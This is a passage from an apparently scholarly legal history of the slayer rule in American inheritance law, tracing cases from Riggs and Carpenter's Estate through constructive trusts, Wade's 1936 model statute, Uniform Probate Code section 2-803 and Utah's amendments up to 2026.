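*Carpenter's Estate*, also decided in 1895, concerned a son who had murdered his father, James Carpenter, to get his estate. The state had executed the son, and the widow had been an accessory after the fact, meaning that she helped her son after the crime. Justice Green of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that both had inherited. He reasoned that there could not be "a public policy leading to one conclusion" when a positive statute directed the opposite one.

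This argument begs the question a little. If Earl's interpretive argument was right, the statute's general words did not apply to murderers, so the statute and policy did not conflict. Green did not really engage with this point. He wrote that the law designated the son, that the law "must have its way because there is no other way", and that the crimes of individuals had no bearing on it.

Like Ryan, Green distinguished wills from intestacy. He thought the New York court had only set aside a private document for fraud, whereas the Carpenter relatives were asking him to set aside the positive law of the state. He seems to have missed the part of *Riggs* where Earl applied the same rule to intestacy, as a New York judge later remarked.

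Justice Williams dissented in one short paragraph. He agreed that the widow should keep her share, since she had only helped after the fact. But he wrote, without citing any authority, that he did not think the law could protect the son "in the possession of the fruits of his crime".

### The constitutional ban on forfeiture

Green's other ground was the state constitution, which provided that no attainder should work corruption of blood or, beyond the offender's lifetime, "forfeiture of estate to the commonwealth". Pennsylvania's penalty for murder was hanging. Green reasoned that excluding the son could only be a punishment for his act, and that the courts could not invent a punishment the legislature had not prescribed.

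The wording of the clause does not help him much. It prohibits forfeiture *to the commonwealth*, but it was James Carpenter's relatives who were claiming his estate. The next sentence of the clause protects the estates of people who take their own lives. The drafters were evidently thinking about whether a wrongdoer keeps his own property, as under the old law of forfeiture, which is a different question from whether a killer can acquire somebody else's.

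In *Deem*, Shauck admitted that the relatives' claim "would not involve a forfeiture of estate", because they contended that the land had never become Elmer Sharkey's. He relied instead on the separate ban on corruption of blood, and treated it only as something that might have made legislators hesitate. Later Ohio judges were less careful. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1931) quoted the whole clause, including the ban on forfeiture, to support a husband's right to inherit from a wife he might have murdered.

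The Illinois Supreme Court relied on all three grounds in *Wall v. Pfanschmidt* (1914). The plaintiffs alleged that Ray Pfanschmidt had murdered his father, mother and sister in September 1912, along with a schoolteacher who boarded with them, and had then set fire to the farmhouse. A jury had sentenced him to death for his sister's murder, but the court had since ordered a new trial. In the property dispute, the court took the allegations as true and held that he had inherited from all three relatives. Much of the opinion repeats Ryan and Shauck nearly word for word. The court reasoned that the statute was unambiguous, that only the legislature could change the policy behind it, and that the state constitution did not allow a conviction to cause forfeiture of estate.

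### Missouri's answer and the count of states

The most substantial opinion on the other side came from Missouri. George Evans killed his wife Lillie in Kansas City in August 1903 and killed himself about three hours later. The couple had no children, and an 1895 statute gave a widower half of a childless wife's estate. George's two children by an earlier marriage claimed that half through him, and the trial judge gave it to them. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the ruling in *Perry v. Strawbridge* (1908), in an opinion by Judge Graves, and left the whole estate with Lillie's mother and sisters.

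Graves "frankly" conceded that most courts disagreed with him, and some of his opinion is simply indignant. But he improved on Earl's account of why unwritten maxims should affect a statute. In 1816 Missouri's lawmakers had adopted the common law by statute, except where legislation changed it. The no-profit maxim was part of the common law. The inheritance statutes didn't mention the maxim, let alone repeal it, so both were in force and a court had to read them together. On this account the maxim does not outrank the statute, because the legislature had adopted it by statute and could repeal it the same way.

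Graves held that George had never acquired any interest in Lillie's property and so had none to forfeit. The St. Louis lawyer William Woerner wrote in his 1920s survey, *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder*, that this fully answered the constitutional objection.

The weak point in *Perry* is Graves's assumption that the common law had long barred murderers from inheriting from their victims. This is doubtful, since felony forfeiture had left English judges little occasion to develop such a rule. As evidence, Graves quoted the third edition of *Wharton on Homicide*. Six years later, in *Wall*, the Illinois court quoted a passage two sections further on in the same edition as authority that the prevailing rule was the opposite. Illinois had also adopted the common law by statute, in 1819, and counsel there made Graves's argument. The court replied that the inheritance statutes had wholly replaced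 the common law on the subject.

Graves was right about the numbers. Woerner listed two states against the killer, New York and Missouri, and thirteen in the killer's favour: North Carolina, Nebraska, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Minnesota, Oklahoma and West Virginia. He reported that recent decisions had "come thick and fast", all of them for the killer.

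The count somewhat overstates the majority. Woerner agreed with the majority view, and he took much of his material from a treatise that bore his own surname. More importantly, several of the decisions he listed came from states whose legislatures had already acted against killers. In one Iowa case, for example, the court held that the state's slayer statute did not cover a widow's share because she did not technically take it by inheritance. Whether to extend an existing slayer statute is a narrower question than the one in *Riggs*, so such decisions offer less guidance on what courts should do when the legislature has said nothing. Woerner also left out Tennessee, whose highest court had endorsed the no-profit maxim in 1903 in a passage that Graves quoted at length.

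Even with those corrections, *Riggs* was plainly the minority view, and in some places it remained so for more than thirty years. Wisconsin adopted New York's position in 1927. In *Wilson v. Randolph* (1928), the Nevada Supreme Court refused to reconsider a murderer's inheritance and said that the cases against such inheritance "trench upon legislative power".

### Title passes, but the killer cannot keep it

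A note in the *Harvard Law Review* proposed a different solution in 1891, and the journal published another note on the problem in 1894. The Harvard professor James Barr Ames gave the problem its fullest early treatment in *Can a Murderer Acquire Title by His Crime and Keep It* (1897). He concluded that the murderer acquires title but cannot keep it.

Ames thought the courts had confused these questions. Earl and Graves wanted to stop the murderer from profiting, so they denied that he had ever acquired title. Green and the later Nebraska court let him profit because they thought the statute clearly gave him title. Ames considered both Nebraska opinions wrong in principle, but found the second more unsatisfactory because it favoured the murderer.

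His own solution was the constructive trust, which works like this:

1. The will or the intestacy statute operates as written, and the killer becomes the legal owner.
2. The people who would have taken the property if he had been out of the way sue him in equity.
3. If they prove the killing, the court orders him to hold the property for them and hand it over.
4. If he has already sold it, the court applies the trust to the money he received.

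The order is directed at the killer personally and leaves the will and the statute unchanged. He need not have agreed to be a trustee, because a constructive trust is a remedy and does not depend on anyone's intention to create one. Benjamin Cardozo, later a Supreme Court justice, called it "the formula through which the conscience of equity finds expression". Vanneman quotes this definition in *The Constructive Trust* and adds that equity judges usually gave direct commands, which put pressure on the defendant to obey.

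Courts already imposed constructive trusts on people who had obtained a gift in a will by fraud. John Norton Pomeroy's standard treatise on equity called it astonishing that so many judges had missed the analogy, but added that in most of the cases nobody seems to have pointed it out to them. Many of the thirteen states in Woerner's count had decided only that title passes to the killer, which Ames also believed. Of the leading decisions, only *Wall* directly considered a constructive trust and rejected it.

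New York adopted the idea in *Ellerson v. Westcott* (1896), before Ames's essay appeared. Munroe Westcott had left land to his wife Elizabeth and others. One of his heirs sued to have the land divided, which a statute allowed only if the heir could show that the gift in the will was "void". The heir asked to add an allegation that Elizabeth had poisoned her husband, which she strongly denied. Chief Judge Andrews of the New York Court of Appeals held that the allegation would not help even if it was true. He wrote that *Riggs* "did not decide that the will was void". The gift had passed legal title to Elizabeth, but if she was a murderer, a court in a different kind of suit could stop her from enjoying the property "by forbidding the enforcement of a legal right".

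All the judges agreed. This reading of *Riggs* is neat but not entirely faithful. The order stopping Elmer Palmer from using the property fits what Andrews said, but the declaration that his aunts were the true owners does not. And if title had passed to Elmer, then Earl's argument that the statute of wills never covered him was wrong, or at least unnecessary. Charles Powers (1948), in *Trusts -- Inheritance by Murderer*, describes *Ellerson* as in effect overruling *Riggs*. That seems about right for the reasoning, though a murderer would have ended up with nothing under either decision.

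### An innocent buyer

Whether the killer ever had title can matter a great deal to other people, even if he loses the property either way.

Suppose a killer inherits a farm and sells it for its full value, $300,000, to a buyer who knows nothing about the murder. By the time the victim's relatives sue, the killer has spent all but $100,000 of the money.

If title never passed to the killer, it did not pass to the buyer either, since a seller generally cannot transfer ownership he does not have. The relatives can recover the farm, and the buyer must try to get his money back from the killer. If title did pass to the killer, subject to a constructive trust, the buyer became the owner, because equity does not enforce such a trust against someone who paid for property without notice of the wrong. As Powers explains, equity instead attaches the trust to the proceeds in the killer's hands.

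| | Who has the farm | Who gets the remaining $100,000 | Buyer's loss | Relatives' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title never passed | Relatives | Buyer | $200,000 | None |
| Title passed, subject to a trust | Buyer | Relatives | None | $200,000 |
| Title passed outright | Buyer | Killer | None | $300,000 |

If the killer had kept all the money, neither the buyer nor the relatives would lose anything under the first two rules. The choice between those rules decides only which innocent party bears the loss of what he has spent, and killers tend to spend the money, at least on lawyers.

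Powers counts the protection of buyers as an advantage of the trust. The usual reasoning is that people must be able to rely on a title that appears good, as it does when it rests on a valid will or a clear line of descent. The victim's relatives are also more likely than a stranger to know how the death came about, and they can sue early. But the buyer chose to deal with the killer, while the relatives had no say in what happened. It is not obvious that the family should bear the loss to make land easier to buy and sell, and a legislature could reasonably decide either way.

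Under a constructive trust, the results in the old cases would also have depended on what the people who dealt with the killer knew. Ransom and Watson knew about the murder when they took Leander Shellenberger's deed, because they were defending him against the charge. Ryan himself held that they had no better rights than their client, so under a constructive trust they would have lost and Joseph would have kept all the land. The lenders in *Deem* might still have won. If they had lent Elmer Sharkey money honestly and without knowing what he had done, equity would have protected their mortgages, and his mother's family would have taken whatever value was left. Shauck did not ask what the lenders knew, because in his view it made no difference.

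### North Carolina and the Restatement

North Carolina's courts had begun the rejection in 1888 by allowing Sarah Owens her dower, but in *Bryant v. Bryant* (1927) the state's highest court adopted the constructive trust. A husband had killed his wife, with whom he owned land in a form that gives the whole to the surviving spouse. Following Ames, the court held that title still passed to the husband, but that he had to hold his wife's interest in trust for her heirs. He could use the land for the rest of his life, as he could have done if she had lived, but he could not sell it outright. On his death the whole would go to her heirs, because the trial judge had in effect found that she would have outlived him.

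The court was careful to take from the husband only what he had gained by the killing. It also distinguished *Owens*, reasoning that the judges in 1888 had treated the widow's claim purely as a question of legal right and had not been asked to use their equitable powers, so their decision did not settle what equity would do.

Because the trust depends on what the killer gained, his motive does not matter. In *Riggs*, Earl had imagined asking lawmakers about a man who killed in order to inherit. The New York Supreme Court's *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy* (1918) dealt with a husband in Rochester who had murdered his wife and then killed himself, with no evidence that he wanted the house they owned together. Judge Thompson, who also caught Green's misreading of *Riggs*, still ruled for the wife's heirs. He asked whether a man who murders a friend, not knowing that the friend's will favours him, should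 be able to claim the gift. He also noted that a strict test of motive would not have justified everything Earl denied Elmer Palmer. Elmer killed to preserve the will, so he can hardly have been trying to inherit without one, but Earl barred him from doing that too.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, included the constructive trust in section 187 of its *Restatement of Restitution* in 1937. Under the text printed in Powers, a person who murders someone who left a will holds any gift under it in trust for those who would have received it "if the devise or bequest had been revoked". If the victim left no will, the murderer holds the inheritance in trust for those who would have been heirs "if he had predeceased the intestate" (if the murderer had died first).

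Earl had not explained how Francis Palmer's farm reached his daughters, and these two clauses provide an explanation. If Francis had revoked the gift to Elmer and made no other, the farm would have passed by intestacy, partly to the daughters and partly to Elmer in his dead father's place. The clause on intestacy then treats Elmer as having died before his grandfather, so the daughters take his part too. The same rule addresses Shauck's worry about innocent children, at least when they are also the victim's descendants, since they can take the share their parent would have had. George Evans's children would still have received nothing in Missouri, because they were not related to Lillie.

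### Whether the trust evades the statute

The argument for the constructive trust is that it leaves the statute alone. Powers argues that a court using it reads no exception into the statute, which operates "in the normal manner", and acts only once the property has reached the murderer. Equity had always treated statutory titles this way. When a court of equity holds an heir to his promise to keep an estate for someone else, few people would say it has amended the intestacy statute. The statute determines who owns the property but has never listed all the duties an owner may owe to others.

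The Illinois court was not persuaded. It said in *Wall* that giving Ray Pfanschmidt "the naked legal title" and making him hold it for his relatives would amount to holding that his crime had forfeited his right to inherit. From his point of view it would, because a title is worth nothing to him if he can't use the property. When legislators provide that a son shall take his father's estate, they presumably mean that he can live on the land and spend the money. Judge Thompson, who was on the other side, wrote more bluntly that equity would step in "though contract, testament or statute be thereby nullified".

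Powers answers the narrower charge of forfeiture by saying that the suit is civil and that the court acts because the murderer has been unjustly enriched, not to punish him. Calling the suit civil does not prove much, since a civil court could also take property as a penalty. The better test is whether the killer keeps what was already his. Forfeiture took a felon's own lands and goods, whereas the husband in *Bryant* kept his own interest in the land and lost only what his wife's death had added to it.

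The wider charge of evasion is harder to dismiss. A judge who imposes a constructive trust must still decide, without guidance from the legislature, that killing the owner is an unconscionable way to acquire an inheritance, which applies Earl's maxim at a later stage of the case. *Homicide -- Effect on Wrongdoer's Inheritance, Intestate and Survivorship Rights* (Ague, 1953) presents the trust as a compromise that placates strict readers of statutes while satisfying the maxim. But it placates those readers only if they care more about who holds title than about who ends up with the money.

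Still, the constructive trust interferes less with the statute than *Riggs* did. Buyers and lenders can rely on the title that the statute confers, and if nobody sues, the killer keeps the property, as the wording provides. The judge relies on doctrine about wrongful acquisition that legislators could have known about when they wrote the statute, so he does not have to guess what they would have said about a murder they never considered. The trust is probably best described as a fairly modest limit on the statute from outside it. Someone who thinks that courts may never limit a clear statute in this way will reject both the trust and *Riggs*.

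Some courts continued to do so. In 1938, the year after the Restatement, the Ohio Court of Appeals heard a claim that a husband who had killed his wife should not "in equity" inherit her property. It cited *Deem* and found no ground for equitable relief. In 1947 the Georgia Supreme Court let a husband inherit from the wife he had murdered because the statute contained no exception. In Pennsylvania the legislature had to intervene. According to *Tarlo's Estate*, a later decision there, a state commission drafted a new section of the inheritance law "to meet the situation presented in Carpenter's Est."

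## Slayer statutes and their gaps, from the first enactments to 2026

Pennsylvania's new section covered the facts of *Carpenter's Estate*, in which the state had convicted and executed the killer, but it didn't cover a killer who died before trial. Schneider's *Barring Slayers' Acquisition of Property Rights in Virginia* (1979) lists *Tarlo's Estate* (1934) among several cases in which a killer's suicide let his heirs take the victim's property. The Missouri court had reached the opposite result in *Perry v. Strawbridge* without a slayer statute, so on this point the judge-made rule protected the victim's family better than Pennsylvania's statute did.

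In the first half of the twentieth century, legislatures often passed a slayer statute to overturn a particular decision, and they tended to write it around the facts of that decision. Courts repeatedly applied the wording literally and let the next killer keep his windfall because his case was slightly different.

### Short statutes, read literally

Iowa's early statute barred anyone who wilfully caused another person's death from inheriting from the victim, but in *Kuhn v. Kuhn* (1904) the Iowa court held that a widow could still take her share because it was technically not an inheritance. Woerner reports that an Indiana court read Indiana's statute the same way in *Mertes' Estate*. Yet a wife who kills her husband must be one of the first cases a legislator drafting such a statute would consider, and North Carolina's legislature had passed its 1889 amendment for exactly that case.

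The Tennessee statute did not cover property that spouses owned by the entirety, which is how married couples often own their home. In this form of joint ownership, the law treats each spouse as owning the whole, so when one dies, the other still owns it and nothing passes through the dead spouse's estate. In *Beddingfield v. Estill* (1907), the court held that the statute did not stop a husband who had killed his wife from keeping what they had owned together.

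Other statutes applied only to people convicted of particular crimes, so courts had to decide which convictions counted. Kansas and Oklahoma had similar provisions barring killers from inheriting. In *Harrison v. Moncravie* (1920), a federal appeals court let a woman convicted in Kansas of killing her husband inherit his Oklahoma land because the Oklahoma statute covered only convictions in Oklahoma. In *Estate of Kirby* (1912), the California court held that a statute barring convicted murderers did not apply to someone convicted of manslaughter.

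Woerner saw these rulings as consistent with the older ones in favour of killers. If judges could not bar killers under a statute that did not mention them, they could not extend a statute that covered only some killers. His reasoning is coherent, but some of the rulings are much easier to defend than others. Murder and manslaughter are different crimes, and California's legislators may well have meant to bar only murderers. But it is hard to see why any legislator would want a widow's right to her victim's land to depend on which state tried her.

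### Benefits that were not inheritances

Later drafters tried adding general words to the end of a list, but this didn't always help. By the 1950s the Kansas statute barred a convicted killer from inheriting from the victim or taking "by will or otherwise". In *Foster's Estate* (1958), a husband had killed his wife, with whom he owned real estate as a joint tenant. (The last surviving joint tenant owns everything, as with ownership by the entirety, but a joint tenant can end the arrangement at any time and take a separate share.) The Kansas court let him keep all of it. According to the law note *Real Property*, the court reasoned that his title dated from the original purchase, so he had taken nothing from his wife when she died, and even the words "or otherwise" did not cover him.

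The court admitted that he had benefited. Before the killing, he shared the property with his wife and would have lost his interest if she had outlived him. Afterwards, he had sole control and no such risk. According to *Real Property*, the court replaced this reality with the common-law fiction that each joint tenant owns the whole from the start. In 1962, the Duke law professor Bolich found in *Acts Barring Property Rights* that only four state statutes expressly covered joint ownership with survivorship.

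Virginia's statute named inheritance, gifts by will and life insurance. In *Blanks v. Jiggetts* (1951), a woman had left property to her husband for his life and then to their son, but the husband had the power to leave it to someone else. The son murdered his father, which removed that risk and gave him the property years early. Virginia's highest court let him have it because it came from his mother's estate and the statute mentioned only his victim's. The court acknowledged that the murder had enriched him, but held that he could keep the benefit "because this statute does not prohibit it." In 1975 a Virginia trial judge, remarking that his was "a Court of law and not a theological institution," relied on *Blanks* to let a husband keep a house he had owned with the wife he murdered.

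The Virginia judges read the statute narrowly because they regarded it as penal, and courts traditionally give a defendant the benefit of any doubt about the scope of a penalty. This repeats Judge Gray's objection. John Wade, whose model statute tried to close these gaps, answered it much as Judge Earl had, by arguing that the killer loses nothing he already has. His reply seems right for most of these cases. The traditional rule also exists partly to give people fair warning of what the law forbids, and people already know that murder is forbidden.

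The most extreme result came from a statute that required a conviction. In Colorado, a man killed his wife and daughter and then himself. His estate could not collect on their life insurance, but in *Smith v. Greenberg* (1950) the court held that it could inherit from them, because the statute barred only a person "convicted of murder" and he could not be convicted after his death.

A court could sometimes fill such a gap with a constructive trust, but only if it thought the legislature had left room for judge-made rules. According to Bolich, several state courts thought so, while the Connecticut court in *Bird v. Plunkett* (1953) treated the statute as the whole law on the subject. On the Connecticut view, a legislature that bars some killers from inheriting implicitly permits the rest to inherit. An incomplete slayer statute can therefore be worse than none in a state whose judges would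 have barred killers without one.

### Wade's model statute of 1936

Wade was a graduate student at Harvard Law School, according to the student newspaper report *March Law Review Has Article on Homicide*, when he published his model statute in the *Harvard Law Review* in March 1936. He required a "wilful and unlawful" killing but no conviction, so suicide before trial made no difference. He also covered people who had helped to arrange the killing beforehand. He then went through the forms of property one at a time, asking in each case what the killer had owned already and what he gained by the death. Schneider sets out his provisions, which she adapts slightly:

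| Property | Effect of the killing under Wade's model |
|---|---|
| Share on intestacy, dower and similar rights | Passes as if the killer had died first |
| Gift in the victim's will | Passes as if the killer had died first |
| Property owned by spouses by the entirety | Half goes to the victim's estate at once, and the killer has the other half for life, after which it goes there too |
| Property owned in joint tenancy | The same, unless the killer has the property divided and takes his half |
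| Property the killer was to receive when the victim died | The victim's estate keeps it for as long as the victim could have expected to live |
| Property the killer would have lost if the victim had lived long enough | The killer keeps it until he would have lost it |
| Property the victim had power to take from the killer | Passes as if the victim had used the power |
| Insurance on the victim's life | Goes to another named beneficiary or the victim's estate |

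Like Earl, Wade resolved every doubt against the killer, so the model assumes that a murdered wife would have outlived her husband.

Wade's rule on property that was to come to the killer later would have changed the result in *Blanks*. Suppose the land there brought in $20,000 a year in rent and the father was expected to live another twelve years. Under Wade's statute, the father's estate would receive the rent for those twelve years, $240,000 in all, and the son would then take the land his mother had left him. Under the Virginia court's reading, the son received the rent as well.

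Wade also included two general provisions. One barred killers and anyone claiming through them from "in any way" acquiring property or receiving a benefit as a result of the death. The other required courts to interpret the statute broadly, not as a penal law, in line with the policy that no one should profit by his own wrong. Although this was the most detailed slayer statute yet, Wade was concerned that judges would read it as narrowly as they had read earlier ones.

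Pennsylvania adopted the model in 1941 and added the words "wherever committed" to the instruction on broad interpretation, which answers the argument that had succeeded in *Harrison*. The Idaho Statutes' *Effect of homicide on distribution* contains the same instruction, including the added words. South Dakota also enacted a scheme based on the model.

North Carolina followed in 1961. Its three earlier statutes, passed in response to *Owens v. Owens*, had dealt mostly with spouses. A committee of three law professors, including Bolich, met about twenty times, and the *Special Report of the General Statutes Commission* (1961) presented their bill as covering "practically every instance" in which someone might acquire property by wrongdoing.

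The new act also had gaps. It required a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, with an exception for killers who died before trial. The exception applied only if someone had sued within a year of the victim's death and proved the killing in civil court. If investigators identified a killer after thirteen months and he then killed himself, the exception would not apply. Bolich conceded soon after the act came into force that these conditions "may be unduly restrictive and sometimes arbitrary."

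### The Uniform Probate Code, step by step

In August 1969 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on wills and inheritance for states to adopt. Its section 2-803 was much shorter than Wade's statute. It covered inheritance, wills, life insurance and joint property but had no separate rules for the more complicated interests in Wade's list, such as the son's interest in *Blanks*. The drafters marked the section as one a state could omit without difficulty.

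They rewrote it in 1990 and removed that marking because they now thought the states should have the same rule. The official comment, reprinted with the text in *Section 2-803. Effect of Homicide on Intestate Succession* (2015), describes the new version as more comprehensive but not different in its main thrust. It works as follows:

1. **Forfeiture.** A person who "feloniously and intentionally" kills the owner loses every benefit that the inheritance statutes would have given him. These include a share on intestacy and the share that a surviving spouse can claim against the terms of a will.
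2. **Revocation.** The killing cancels any gift to the killer that the victim could have cancelled, whether in a will, a trust or an insurance policy. It also cancels the killer's appointment as executor or trustee.
3. **Disclaimer.** The property then passes as if the killer had disclaimed it, which means refusing a gift or inheritance.
4. **Severance.** If killer and victim owned property with a right of survivorship, the killing divides it into separate shares.
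5. **Proof.** A conviction settles the matter once all appeals are over. Without one, a civil court decides whether it is more likely than not that the person would be found criminally accountable for the killing.
6. **Protection of outsiders.** An insurer or bank that pays the killer before receiving written notice of a claim does not have to pay again. A buyer who paid for property without knowing of the killing keeps it. The killer must repay whatever he was not entitled to.
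7. **Residual clause.** Any wrongful acquisition that the section does not cover falls under the principle that a killer cannot profit from his wrong.

A court applying these rules to Elmer Palmer would not need to guess how the lawmakers would have answered. His conviction would prove the killing, and the killing would revoke the gift in his grandfather's will. The statute provides that the killer "forfeits" his inheritance, even though judges in Pennsylvania and Illinois had used that word to explain why their constitutions let him keep it. The drafters could use the word fairly safely because, as Bolich explains, an heir has only an expectation while the owner is alive, and a legislature can decide in advance when expectations become rights.

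The 1969 version treated the killer as having died before the victim. *Effect Of Homicide On Intestate Succession, Wills, Joint Assets Life Insurance*, a tribal code, does the same. The change to disclaimer matters mainly to the killer's own descendants.

The rule on proof is the most controversial of the seven steps, because a person whom a jury has acquitted of murder can still lose the inheritance. The comment justifies this by the different standards of proof, and compares a taxpayer who is acquitted of fraud but still owes the civil penalty. This is a good argument, since an acquittal may mean only that the jury had a reasonable doubt. The criminal standard is so high because a mistaken conviction can take away an innocent person's liberty or life. In a property dispute both sides are private people, and a court that required near-certainty would often give the estate to a probable killer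 instead of the victim's family. But an innocent widow who wins her criminal trial may then have to defend herself again on weaker evidence, and if she loses, the court will have found that she killed her husband, in addition to taking away her inheritance.

Section 2-803's protection of outsiders favours an innocent buyer over the victim's relatives, as a constructive trust does, but part of its wording may go too far. A buyer must have had no notice of the killing, but the same sentence also protects anyone who receives property in payment of "a legally enforceable obligation", even if they knew of the killing. Leander Shellenberger's lawyers would therefore have a respectable argument under the section for keeping the land he gave them as their fee. A court might avoid that result by reading the notice requirement into the second protection too, but that would depart from the wording of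 a statute that was meant to make such departures unnecessary.

Federal law also limits the section. The statute ERISA governs most private pension plans and overrides state laws that relate to them, so a plan might have to pay a killer whom the victim had named as beneficiary. The 1990 drafters therefore provided that if federal law displaces any part of the section, a killer who receives the payment must hand it over to the person who would have been entitled to it under the section.

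### Dividing a $400,000 house

Suppose a husband and wife own a $400,000 house with a right of survivorship, and the husband murders the wife. Her will leaves everything to him, or to her sister if he does not inherit.

Under the usual rule of survivorship, he would own the whole house. Under section 2-803, the killing ends the right of survivorship and turns the couple's interests into "equal tenancies in common", which are separate half shares. The husband keeps his half, worth $200,000. The wife's half goes into her estate, and because the killing also revokes the gift to him in her will, her sister receives that $200,000. Both steps are necessary, because with severance alone he would inherit the wife's half under the will.

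Wade's model would instead have given the sister half the house at once and the other half when the husband died. Schneider suggests that a legislature could also treat the husband as having died first, which would leave him with nothing.

| Rule | Husband | Wife's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Survivorship operates as usual | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Section 2-803 | $200,000 outright | $200,000 |
| Wade's model, for ownership by the entirety | Use of half the house for life | $200,000 at once, and the other half on his death |
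| Husband treated as having died first | Nothing | $400,000 |

The best of these measures of profit depends partly on what the husband could have done lawfully. A joint tenant could have divided the property the day before the murder and taken half, so section 2-803 leaves him about where he was. But an owner by the entirety usually could not divide or sell his half without his wife's agreement, and he might have lost all of it by dying first. Severance gives him a half that he can sell on his own, so the statute lets him gain something by the killing. The gain is small compared with $400,000, and a divorce would generally have divided the house in the same way. The rule is also simple to apply, since nobody has to estimate how long either spouse would have lived. Taking the whole house would do more to prevent a gain, but it would also take a share that the husband had before the murder,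 which is the kind of forfeiture that the state constitutions were written to prevent.

Because the uniform text says "equal", the husband would still keep $200,000 of the house even if the wife had paid for all of it. Under the 1990 version, each owner's share of a joint bank account depends instead on what that person paid in. If the wife had put $80,000 into an account of $100,000, the husband would keep only his own $20,000. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Effect of homicide on intestate succession, wills, trusts, joint assets, life insurance* otherwise follows the uniform wording closely but omits "equal", which leaves more room to argue about who paid for the house.

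If the husband sells the house before anyone has recorded the severance in the land registry, and the buyer relies in good faith on his apparent title, the buyer keeps the whole house. The husband would owe the wife's estate her $200,000, but the estate may not be able to recover it if he has spent the money.

### What the residual clause adds

The seventh step brings back Judge Earl's maxim, which the rest of the statute doesn't use. The 1969 version also had a closing clause, but it referred courts to the principles of the section itself. The 1990 version refers them to "the principle that a killer cannot profit" from the wrong. Hawaii has the same clause, and so does Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 15-11-803*, with slightly different wording.

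The residual clause applies to the son in *Blanks*, although none of the specific rules in section 2-803 do. His land came from his mother, so he forfeited no share of his father's estate and there was no gift from his father to revoke. He and his father had also owned nothing jointly. The clause applies because he acquired twelve years' use of the land by murder. A court can then use Wade's calculation, or the similar one in the Restatement, to help work out what he gained.

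A judge who applies the clause is in a better position than Earl was, because the legislature has enacted the maxim and told judges when to use it. That answers the objection from Commissioner Ryan and Judge Shauck that judges who applied the maxim were legislating. The clause also creates less uncertainty than *Riggs* did, because families, banks and insurers can look up the answer for wills, intestacy, insurance and joint property, which together account for most of what people leave. They face the vaguer principle only when the detailed rules don't cover the case.

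The drafters had good reason to expect that those rules would not cover every case. Legislators had spent decades adding forms of property to slayer statutes, usually after a killer had already benefited from an omission, and a list made in 1990 could not include every new way of holding and transferring wealth that people would invent. Detailed rules are useful because they tell people how the law applies to them. But a court that has only detailed rules may treat every omission as permission, as the Virginia court did, and the residual clause prevents this.

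However, the clause is ambiguous. It applies to a wrongful acquisition "by a killer not covered by this section", and the last five words could describe either the acquisition or the killer. On the narrower reading, the clause extends the section to more kinds of property. On the wider reading, it also covers people whose killings do not meet the section's definition, such as someone who killed recklessly. The comment supports the narrower reading, since it confines the section to intentional killings and excludes accidental ones.

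### Utah's text from 2006 to 2026

Utah is one state that has adjusted the uniform text. Until 2006 its statute used the phrase "feloniously and intentionally kills". The Utah Legislature's *Probate Code Amendments Regarding Homicide* (2006) replaced this with "disqualifying homicide", which means any felony homicide under the state's criminal code except automobile homicide. The killing therefore no longer has to be intentional.

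The 2006 bill also added an exception for cases without a conviction. If a civil court finds that someone committed a disqualifying homicide, it can still let that person inherit when disinheritance "would create a manifest injustice". Utah courts can therefore use the residual clause to disqualify people whom the detailed rules wrongly miss, and this exception to spare people whom they wrongly include.

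The current version of Utah's slayer statute, *Effect of homicide on intestate succession, wills, trusts, joint assets, life insurance*, took effect on July 1, 2026. After the 2026 amendment, its basic rules on forfeiture, revocation, disclaimer, severance, proof and innocent buyers are the same as those in the Utah Code of 2012, which still had the 2006 wording.

| | Before 2006 | 2006 wording | In force from July 2026 |
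|---|---|---|---|
| Killings covered | Felonious and intentional | Any felony homicide except automobile homicide | The same, with the exception now also naming automobile homicide involving a handheld device |
| Relief for manifest injustice | None | Available if there is no conviction | The same |
| Residual clause applies to | "a killer" | "one who kills another under circumstances not covered" | The same |
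| Freezing the killer's property | No provision | No provision | Available before a court decides who killed the victim |

The last row shows the most important difference, which dates from before 2026. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 473* (2019) proposed a constructive trust over a killer's property to secure the payment of damages. That bill evidently failed, because *H.B. 314* (2022) still describes the section as last amended in 2006. The 2022 bill passed with a broader version of the proposal.

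Under the current text, the victim's estate can ask a court to freeze a suspected killer's assets, require a bond, or impose a constructive trust that takes effect from the time of the killing. A court can issue a restraining order without warning the suspect if the property will probably be needed to pay damages and would probably disappear if the suspect were warned.

These powers go further than the no-profit maxim because they cover everything the killer owns, including property unconnected to the victim. But they hold the property only until a court has decided the claims against it. The family must still win a judgment for damages before it can take any of the killer's own money.

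Utah's revisions of the residual clause introduced a small fault. The 2006 bill had defined "killer" as a person who commits a disqualifying homicide. The revised clause was meant to cover other people, so the drafters changed its wording to "one who kills". The current version begins with those words but ends with the principle that "a killer cannot profit from the killer's wrong." Under the 2006 definition, that principle concerns only people who commit disqualifying homicides, yet the clause applies it to people who have not. A literal-minded judge could conclude that the clause has no effect in the cases it was written to cover. A sensible court is unlikely to read it that way, but *Harrison*, which such a court might have decided differently, is a reason not to rule it out.

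### The states with a statute, and New York

In 1960, twenty-six states had a statute that barred killers from taking under their victims' wills, according to a survey printed in the North Carolina commission's report. Sixteen of those statutes required a conviction. By 2001, nearly every state had adopted a slayer statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff*. That case concerned a divorced husband's pension and life insurance. The Court held that ERISA overrode the state law at issue, but left open whether it also overrides slayer statutes.

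New York is the best-known exception. Its legislature has enacted a narrow provision on joint bank accounts but never a general slayer statute, so its courts still rely on *Riggs* and the maxim to bar killers from inheriting in ordinary cases about wills and intestacy. Most other states now have detailed rules for these cases.

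## Which killings and which heirs the rule covers

England, like New York, has no general slayer statute. Its judges made the slayer rule, which English lawyers call the forfeiture rule. Unlike the old forfeiture for felony, it does not take property the killer already owned. Few people dispute the rule when an heir has murdered for money. The hard cases involve people who killed through carelessness, out of mercy or while mentally ill, and relatives who did nothing wrong. In some of these cases, English judges applied the rule so strictly that Parliament limited it.

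### From *Cleaver* to the Forfeiture Act

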